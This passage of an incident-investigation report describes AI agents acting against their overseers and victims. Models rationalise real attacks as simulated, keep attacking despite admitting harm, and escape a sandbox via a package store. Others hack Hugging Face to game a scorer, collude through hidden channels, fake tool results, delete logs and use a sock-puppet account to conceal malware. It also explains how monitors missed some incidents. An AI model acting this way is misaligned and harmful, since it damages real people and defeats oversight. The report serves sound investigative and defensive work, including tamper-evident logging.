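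Reading what the model wrote is quick and helps investigators find the moments worth testing, but a model doesn't always write down what influenced it. It can also write the same sentence for an honest mistake as for a convenient excuse, so Anthropic couldn't tell which it was from the text alone.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, compared with about 1% during the run. This was strong evidence against the July explanation, because the model clearly had the knowledge to interpret the evidence correctly.

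The gap probably overstates the bias, though. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model often didn't address that question. The original also had good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions described an exercise without internet access. Anthropic acknowledged in August that this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, the odds would still be about 50 to 1 for a simulation, so it would be reasonable to call that output simulated. After seven independent outputs, the odds would be 128 to 99 for the real internet. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. The outputs weren't fully independent, since a very good simulation could have produced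 all of them, but the model never systematically tested whether it was in one.

The internal research model ran tests and reasoned about the results for roughly 50,000 tokens. It classified 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy assessing the same evidence. The model then concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

### Questioning the model partway through

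Investigators can cut off a transcript at any point, add a message from a human, and sample the model's answer. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, at about action 70, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400.

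The figure jumped back to about 40% after action 1,690, when the scaffolding replaced earlier messages with a summary. The timing suggests that the answers depended partly on how the context was worded, not just on the evidence the model had seen.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be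 honest reports of what the model believed.

In 89% of its answers, by contrast, Opus 4.7 said that its target was a real company, and in 75% it said that it had authorisation to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

That concession is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second question strongly suggested the answer. The same applies to the internal research model, which at least partly admitted bias in every answer after Anthropic described the bias to it. But models don't always agree with such suggestions. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time at the key decision in its own transcript.

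### Editing the transcript and running it again

Resampling means running a model many times from one point in a transcript. If investigators change one thing in the transcript first, they can see whether the model's actions change too. The method doesn't depend on the model explaining its actions honestly.

Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. In some runs, investigators added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. In runs from action 67, these signs raised the share in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of these runs, with or without the added signs. In runs from action 58, that rate stayed between 74% and 89%.

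If Mythos 5 had been attacking because it believed it was in a simulation, casting doubt on that belief should have reduced the attacks. The belief still made some difference. When investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

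A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task had a strong effect that faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

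Opus 4.7 responded to quite different information:

| What investigators added to the transcript | Runs with any action against the real company | Runs with changes to data, login bypasses or scans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system refusing access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

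More proof that the company was real made little difference, since Opus 4.7's reasoning already described it as real. Whether the model had permission did matter, even though this question came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of the re-runs. Clearer rules about scope would therefore probably have prevented this incident, but with Mythos 5 their effect might have faded within a few turns.

At action 1,238, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company, labelled the company out of scope and ended the attack on its own. When Anthropic resampled from that point and let the model take up to 10 more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs, and in none when the company name was fictitious.

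Anthropic also tried writing the start of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed off in every run when this opening described the situation as real, and in none when it described the situation as simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so inserted text can have an effect whatever its content. The 100% result should therefore be compared with the 14% rate.

One further edit suggests why the model had looked for other targets. Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, then resampled from the point where the model found that its target was down. The model gave up within four turns every time.

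### Examining activations

Anthropic used two tools to compare the models' activations with their written output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary text. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens picked up words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, the NLA's descriptions contained a sign that the environment was real. This could mean the model had doubts it didn't write down.

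The evidence is weak because NLAs can make things up and Anthropic gives no comparison rate for the 19%. The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic says these signs could be innocent, since a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text if the model is writing an argument for carrying on.

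The internal research model provides a somewhat better test because there was a comparison group. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on with the task anyway in 210 of those 225. The NLA showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210, but no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

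Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. For this question, the edited transcripts seem more useful. The models' own accounts led Anthropic to its July claim, and resampling showed that what Mythos 5 said didn't match what it did. Neither method settles what it means for a model to believe something, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about that.

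### Judging a model by one transcript

The resamples suggest that it was by chance that the internal research model stopped when it realised it was attacking a real company. Someone who read only the original transcript could reasonably have concluded that the model normally stops in that situation.

The 5.5% figure has two different interpretations. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if its decisions were closely linked, a run that didn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Investigators would need much longer resamples to find out.

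Incident transcripts are also an unrepresentative sample, because investigators usually study them after something has gone wrong. All four Opus 4.7 runs in the incident attacked the same company, and Anthropic concentrated on the one with the most aggressive actions. Investigators can estimate frequency better if they include uneventful runs as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran Mythos 5 through an exercise 43 times in its own July testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of those runs. That puts the underlying rate for this exercise at roughly 11% to 35%.

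### AISI's October replay

In the most serious of those runs, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer it was targeting.

The team took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and had the usual software compact it into a summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then made up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another model invented the tool results, so nothing reached the internet. The team ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of editing, from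 no edits to 16, and counted preparations for an attack as continuing it.

With all 16 edits in place, the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples, so the true rate is probably at least 89%. When the team added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In separate runs, the team asked Mythos 5 about the situation instead of letting it continue. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behavior stayed the same even though its answers changed with the evidence. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

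This gap between the models' words and actions depended on what the team asked. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, where a single line about a live host stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan. AISI edited a summary when the model was already about to act, then let it run for many turns. If reminders lose much of their effect within three turns, facts in a summary might too.

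Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and judged 15 kinds of reason clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic world, though a date in 2026 was to be expected because the model had been in service only since June of that year.

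Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. All the invalid reasons favoured continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. The pattern may be less one-sided than it appears, because reviewers who know that the maintainer was real may be more likely to miss a bad argument for the right answer.

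### Simulated tools and model graders

To see whether the behaviour went beyond one incident, both organisations built new exercises in which a model supplied the tool results. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

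Mythos 5 had the worst results in both studies among the models they both tested, but the figures for the newer Claude models differ widely. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as creating a fake identity, and its simulator tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither set of rates is a reliable forecast for ordinary use.

Simulated results cause a more basic problem, because investigators can't easily tell biased reasoning from a correct guess. In every harmful run of Anthropic's exercise, the model had correctly said that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so the team left that model out of the main replay results. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking harmful behaviour in such runs seriously, because models in real incidents also said their surroundings were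 simulated.

Newer models may also detect that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, while more recent Claude models raised it much more often. Their better results could therefore reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both.

Starting from the middle of an old transcript can also mislead. The model inherits earlier harmful actions and may continue them, and the situation is even more artificial if another model took those actions. Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every one-turn resample from Mythos 5's key decision. Those results alone would have looked like a clean record, but Anthropic also ran the full simulations that produced the 31%.

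Both organisations relied on models to classify the results, because there were too many for people to read. AISI used Opus 5 to run and grade the simulations, although Opus 5 was also one of the models under test. Anthropic's staff read flagged outputs but could not check every grade.

Comparing conditions helps show whether grader errors explain a result. If a grader wrongly recorded a stop in 5% of runs, the internal research model could appear to stop in about 5% of runs even if it never did. But the grader recorded no stops when the company's name was fictitious, so such errors probably don't explain the 5.5% stop rate. Anthropic likewise has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

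### Would monitors have caught the incidents?

Anthropic ran several monitors over the three transcripts. One, the auto-mode classifier from its coding product Claude Code, checks each action before the agent carries it out. Another, its offline monitor, uses Opus 4.8 to read finished transcripts.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
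| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident, because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation, so the biased reasoning that accompanied the attack would also have helped conceal it. The auto-mode classifier's low figure for the internal research model may have a more ordinary cause, since that model's attack looked much like a normal exercise and the classifier is instructed not to block those.

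A test on a finished transcript can't show what the model would have done after a block, so Anthropic resampled a limited number of runs from that point. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic expects that the classifier would have eventually stopped Mythos 5, but did not test this enough to say how often the model would have got through.

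Anthropic's new blocking monitors succeeded on the incident transcripts, which is encouraging, but the test wasn't demanding because Anthropic built the monitors after the July incidents and knew what they had to catch. A fairer test would use an escape the builders had never seen.

### Looking for a cause in training

Even a good account of the model's reasoning does not explain how it came to reason that way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training.

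Anthropic had that information and still found no single root cause. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, a classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early episodes and 2.0% of its late ones. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

Anthropic found a decision that it now regrets. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that taught the model appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic trained another version without them. Staff found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it.

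Later, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through its training and trained it further on a broader set of such tasks. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 10 is worst, this copy averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training reduces biased reasoning, but it can't show that the first version would have left PyPI alone.

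### METR's independent investigation

Anthropic designed these experiments, chose the graders and has a stake in the results. AISI's replay is a partial check, although its team worked closely with Anthropic and studied a separate incident. Outsiders can read the published Mythos 5 transcript, but they can't resample it without access to the model or examine the model's activations without its weights.

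Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic has examined in less depth. METR can read transcripts and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI is giving METR its own transcripts for a separate review.

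## Combining records held by several parties and showing that they are intact

The transcripts that Anthropic is sharing with METR don't record everything that happened inside the organisations Claude attacked. When an agent acts on other people's systems, several parties usually each hold part of the evidence. Investigators have to find out who holds which records, find something that links them, and check that nobody, including the agent, has changed them.

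| Party | Records it usually holds | What it can establish alone | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, training data, classifier scores, any prompts and outputs it keeps | Whether its model wrote the text, and whether training contributed | How much damage followed |
| Cloud platform | Accounts, machines, network connections | Which customer's machine connected where, and when | Why the agent made the connection |
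| Deploying company | System prompt, tool calls and results, retrieved documents, agent memory | What the agent read and did | Whether the cause lay in the model's training |
| Outside tester | Task instructions, transcripts and network logs from its own tests | What the model did in those tests | How the model came to behave that way |
| Victim | Logs of its own systems | What the intruder did there | Which model did it, and why |

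Contracts can change who has what, as they do under zero data retention and on Amazon Bedrock.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their process model around an investigator's access to records, which they think matters more than the type of AI system. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and details of how the developer trained it. Grey-box access covers the deployment, including logs, system prompts, document stores and tool calls, but not the model's internals. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour, and needs the provider's help to get anything more.

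In one example, a financial advice firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, hidden instructions, a model update or a weak check on transactions. The firm has grey-box access, so it can compare its logs with the document store and re-run the parts it controls, but it can't inspect the model. The provider has white-box access and can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with black-box access may have to experiment on a substitute model that imitates the original, and its conclusions deserve much less confidence.

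Access also determines what each party can preserve. The provider can hash and sign its weights and datasets, and the firm can copy its document store before the contents change. The regulator can keep inputs, outputs and times, but the provider may update the model without notice, and nobody outside the provider can then repeat the regulator's tests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found little published work on preserving evidence with black-box access or on transferring it between organisations, and no standard way for providers to disclose it.

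These levels describe access to the AI system, so they don't indicate how much a party knows about the harm. A victim may know nothing about the model but have detailed logs of the machines the model attacked. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face had the victim's logs and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that got in through the company's dataset-processing software. A malicious dataset made one of the company's servers run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

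Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and detected the intrusion when several of these signals fitted together. Its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to interpret. Most of the intruder's roughly 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so investigators had to pick out the few that had extended its access.

Hugging Face had AI agents read the whole log. They rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials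 in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face's later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the intrusion, with examples of the commands.

Hugging Face could tell from its own records that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and which systems the agent had reached. It didn't know which model the agent used, or even whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or one anybody could download.

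### How the two investigations met

OpenAI had the transcripts but didn't notice the attack while it was happening. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to write a working attack that uses a known software flaw. They weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for them. They found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet.

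OpenAI had come close to discovering the problem before the attack. When Artifactory failed on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the incident response leaders didn't realise that agents had been using it to exchange messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory. The flagged activity wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI saw no connection at first.

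While tracing the alert, OpenAI's staff found an account on another company's storage service where agents had left files. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

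The server name is probably the strongest of these links. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could also have found them, but an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to involve OpenAI's internal server. If Hugging Face had noticed that name by 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by sharing what they had found.

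Together, their records give this timeline:

| July 2026 | From Hugging Face | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 9 | Attack begins | An agent gets past network controls through Artifactory |
| 10 | | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and share them |
| 11–13 | Intruder moves through internal systems; attack ends on 13 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data |
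| 16 | Discloses the intrusion; model unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 | | Monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 | Confirms matching credentials, server name and storage account | Finds the credentials and contacts Hugging Face |

Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first use of the exposed credentials to 10 July and the first code on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. The companies may be counting different events as the start, because OpenAI's agents had been trying to fetch material from Hugging Face since 8 July.

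### What only the transcripts could explain

Hugging Face's logs didn't show why the agents had attacked. The fullest outside account of their reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

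About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate through folder names in Artifactory. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored the test.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits better with its finding that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They still wanted to break into Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer.

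METR also had to check whether it had the right transcripts, because OpenAI had selected them. OpenAI's first set, about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, including some from the first set. METR then chose 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so the dataset contained slightly more than 90% of what agents had done on the board.

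Comparing the messages with the transcripts was a good test because separate systems had recorded them. Artifactory stored the messages and the evaluation software stored the transcripts, so a message with no matching action in the transcripts revealed a gap.

Investigators need the times of individual actions to match a transcript with a victim's log, but the transcripts had only approximate start and end times. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls.

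METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. These analysis agents made mistakes that METR didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One didn't make clear that an agent in the attack had been malicious and deceptive when it gave an innocent-sounding description of a change it proposed to Hugging Face's code. METR saw no specific case of an analysis agent lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

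In September, outside researchers found another copy of some of the evidence. The agents had used a link-shortening service to store pieces of code, with each link holding one piece and the address of the next. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the researchers followed these chains and rebuilt more than 80,000 pieces of code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it already had, but it hadn't known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. The match helps confirm Hugging Face's records because the copies had been on a service it didn't run.

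### An incident with most of the records in one place

AISI had both the network logs and the transcripts when its own tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

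Staff then checked all 122 runs with automated scanning and manual review. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs: 17 by Claude Mythos 5, and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in one run. The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent had escaped.

AISI could trace a suspicious connection to the responsible agent within the hour, whereas Hugging Face didn't learn which company's models had attacked it until a week after the attack ended. But AISI still needed GitHub's help to notify the users the agent had contacted and remove what it had left behind. Removing such material can destroy evidence, so investigators should copy it first, as OpenAI did with the files in the agents' storage account.

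The most serious run, which AISI replayed in October, also shows how an agent can alter the evidence. After somebody warned publicly that Mythos 5's code contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a diagram of this run from AISI's technical report. The agent used a second account, posing as another person, to claim to have reviewed the code and found no malware. It planned to post this claim a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would look unconnected. It then thanked the second account for its "independent verification".

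Someone who read only the GitHub page might have thought that two programmers were disagreeing with one anxious critic. AISI also had the transcript, so it could tell that a single agent ran both accounts.

### Making changes to a log detectable

Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own sessions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed clear interest in doing so, usually to fool the scorer. Some deleted logs on their own machines, but METR later read other copies.

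Operators can make such changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash function turns any file into a short number. In a hash chain, the software calculates the hash of each new entry together with the previous hash:

h_n = H(h_{n−1}, e_n)

Here e_n is the new entry, H is the hash function and h_n is the new hash. In the example of the supplier's poisoned web page, suppose the agent's log records only how many kilobytes each action involved. The agent read a 12 KB page, sent a 45 KB email containing the contract, and sent a 30 KB summary. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, it gives the hashes below. Somebody then changes the 45 to 5 to hide the attachment:

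| Action | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read page | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Send contract | 45 | 32 | 5 | 89 |
| Send summary | 30 | 60 | 30 | 71 |

The last entry is the same in both versions, but its hash has changed from 60 to 71 because the hash also depends on everything before that entry. A forger can easily cheat this toy function by also changing the last entry to 19, which makes the final hash 60 again. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which was designed to make it infeasible to find a second input with the same hash.

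A hash chain can't protect a log from somebody who controls all of it. That person could change the entry and replace the old hashes with 89 and 71, and the file would still be consistent. Only someone who had kept the original hash, 60, would notice. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a place the forger can't reach. If it sends one every minute, a forger can rewrite only the last minute or so without contradicting a hash held elsewhere.

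The operator's logging software can also sign each of these hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key, such as a customer who receives a copy of the log, can then check that the copy matches what the operator signed. But anyone who steals the private key can sign a forged log. OpenAI's agents obtained a key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens and used it to make themselves administrators, so an operator shouldn't store its logging key where an agent might reach it. Dedicated hardware can sign hashes without releasing the key.

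A hash chain is awkward when a victim needs to check only one session, because the victim also needs the hash of every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four sessions, A, B, C and D, it works as follows:

1. The operator hashes each session, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a together with b to get ab, and c together with d to get cd.
3. It hashes ab together with cd to get a single number, the root, and deposits the root with an outside party.

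To prove that session C was in the log, the operator gives the victim C, d and ab. The victim hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines cd with ab, and checks that the result matches the deposited root. The victim never sees the other three sessions. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of the hypothetical operator's 2 million daily sessions needs 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256.

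Merkle trees can also reduce the conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data. The operator can delete session A on schedule and keep only its hash, a, and the proofs for the other sessions will still work. The operator should add a random number to each session before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a very short session and confirm the guess from the hash.

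Hashes show whether a record has changed but can't restore the original. Write-once storage preserves the original because no one, including an administrator, can overwrite or delete a record until a set date. The operator should keep this storage under a separate account and allow the agent's software only to add records.

METR studied a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the computers running Artifactory. METR thinks it unlikely that they edited the board but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had kept hourly copies in write-once storage outside that system, METR could have compared them with the 20 July copy to check for edits.

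*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of logs from level 0 to level 3. Level 0 has no protection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 uses hash chains, and level 3 uses digital signatures. Only two of the approaches surveyed in the paper made changes to the records detectable.

Speed is unlikely to be the main reason. In tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which would add roughly 15 seconds to a long run of 1,800 actions.

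### What an unaltered log can't show

An unaltered log can still contain false information. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had faked the results of tool calls. The agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that ran their commands. In one test, the transcript shows an agent running a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran.

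OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This may be compatible with METR's finding if the logging software accurately stored the false result it received. A hash chain over that transcript would show no problem. Scoring how likely the model was to have written the text wouldn't reveal one either, because the model did write that command and receive that result.

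All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but well-made fakes would be harder to spot. Investigators can instead search for the visible steps agents had to take before they could fake anything.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. A policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, and a person approved the second attempt, but the log omits both events. An auditor who saw only the query and the final email couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the rules or worked around them.

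Nian and colleagues note that a missing entry may mean either that a step didn't happen or that the software didn't record it. Recording the start and end of each step separately would help, because a start without an end would reveal a gap. The researchers also prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, no number of entries can establish whether the agent broke the rule. For example, if a tool requires a user's approval and the log has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether the user approved a call, however many tool calls it records.

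Nian and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on what investigators can recover when ordinary logs are missing, and they recovered some of the information needed to assign responsibility. That information could help investigators decide which agent to examine, but it is weaker evidence than a record made at the time. Many systems may need this kind of recovery, since a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects found 617 security problems. The researchers take this as a sign that agent software widely lacks even the basic security that trustworthy logs depend on.

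Investigators can use a second party's log to estimate how much is missing from the first. Suppose an operator's transcripts record 400 connections from its agent to a victim, the victim's log records 500, and 380 appear in both. The operator has 380 of the victim's 500, or 76%. If the two logs miss connections independently, the operator's 400 should also be about 76% of all the connections, so the true total is about 526. The two logs together contain 520 different connections, so about 6 are probably missing from both. The true total could be much higher if the agent deliberately hid some connections from both parties, because the misses would not be independent.

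### Chain of custody and the duty to preserve logs

Investigators need to be able to show what happened to evidence after they collected it. They can do this with a chain of custody, a written record of who held each item, when they received it and what they did with it. An engineer who exports a transcript would note the source, the time, the search that found it and the file's hash. Each recipient recalculates the hash before accepting the file. If a lawyer's copy has a different hash from the engineer's, the record shows at which handover the file changed.

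The search needs to be recorded because a selection of genuine files can still be misleading. OpenAI told METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. A Merkle proof could have confirmed that each transcript came from the original log, but not that OpenAI had supplied every relevant one. METR's check with 100 messages was better suited to detecting missing transcripts.

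Redaction complicates the chain of custody between organisations. Hugging Face asked the outside researchers to remove user names and details of its infrastructure before publishing the code they had rebuilt. A redacted file has a different hash from the original, so whoever redacts it should keep both versions, record both hashes and list what they removed. Investigators who use AI to read the evidence should keep the AI's summaries separate from the original records, and note which model wrote them and with what instructions. Otherwise, someone could mistake an error like those METR's analysis agents made for a fact from the log.

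In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court may do when a party loses electronic records. It applies if the party should have kept the records because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one, didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The court may go further only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the records. It can then presume that the records were unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party.

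The hypothetical operator with the 30-day window learned of a bypass on day 120. If a victim's lawyer threatens to sue on day 125 but the operator doesn't stop automatic deletion until day 132, it loses the records from days 95 to 101, and a court could reasonably ask why. The duty to preserve records might even have begun on day 120, if the operator could already foresee a claim. The records it deleted before day 120 are probably not a problem under this rule, unless it had an earlier reason to expect a lawsuit.

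If the victim's logs show everything the agent did on the victim's systems, the court may decide that they replace part of what the operator lost. The logs are unlikely to replace the agent's chain of thought, which may be the best evidence of whether anyone had told the agent to attack.

An agent might also delete the records itself. Under the official notes to Rule 37(e), a party may not be at fault when a software attack destroys its records, but courts may need to consider whether it knew of the risk and protected against it. METR published its findings in August 2026, so an operator would now struggle to argue that it couldn't have known an agent might tamper with its own logs.

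## Reporting what was found and learning from incident databases

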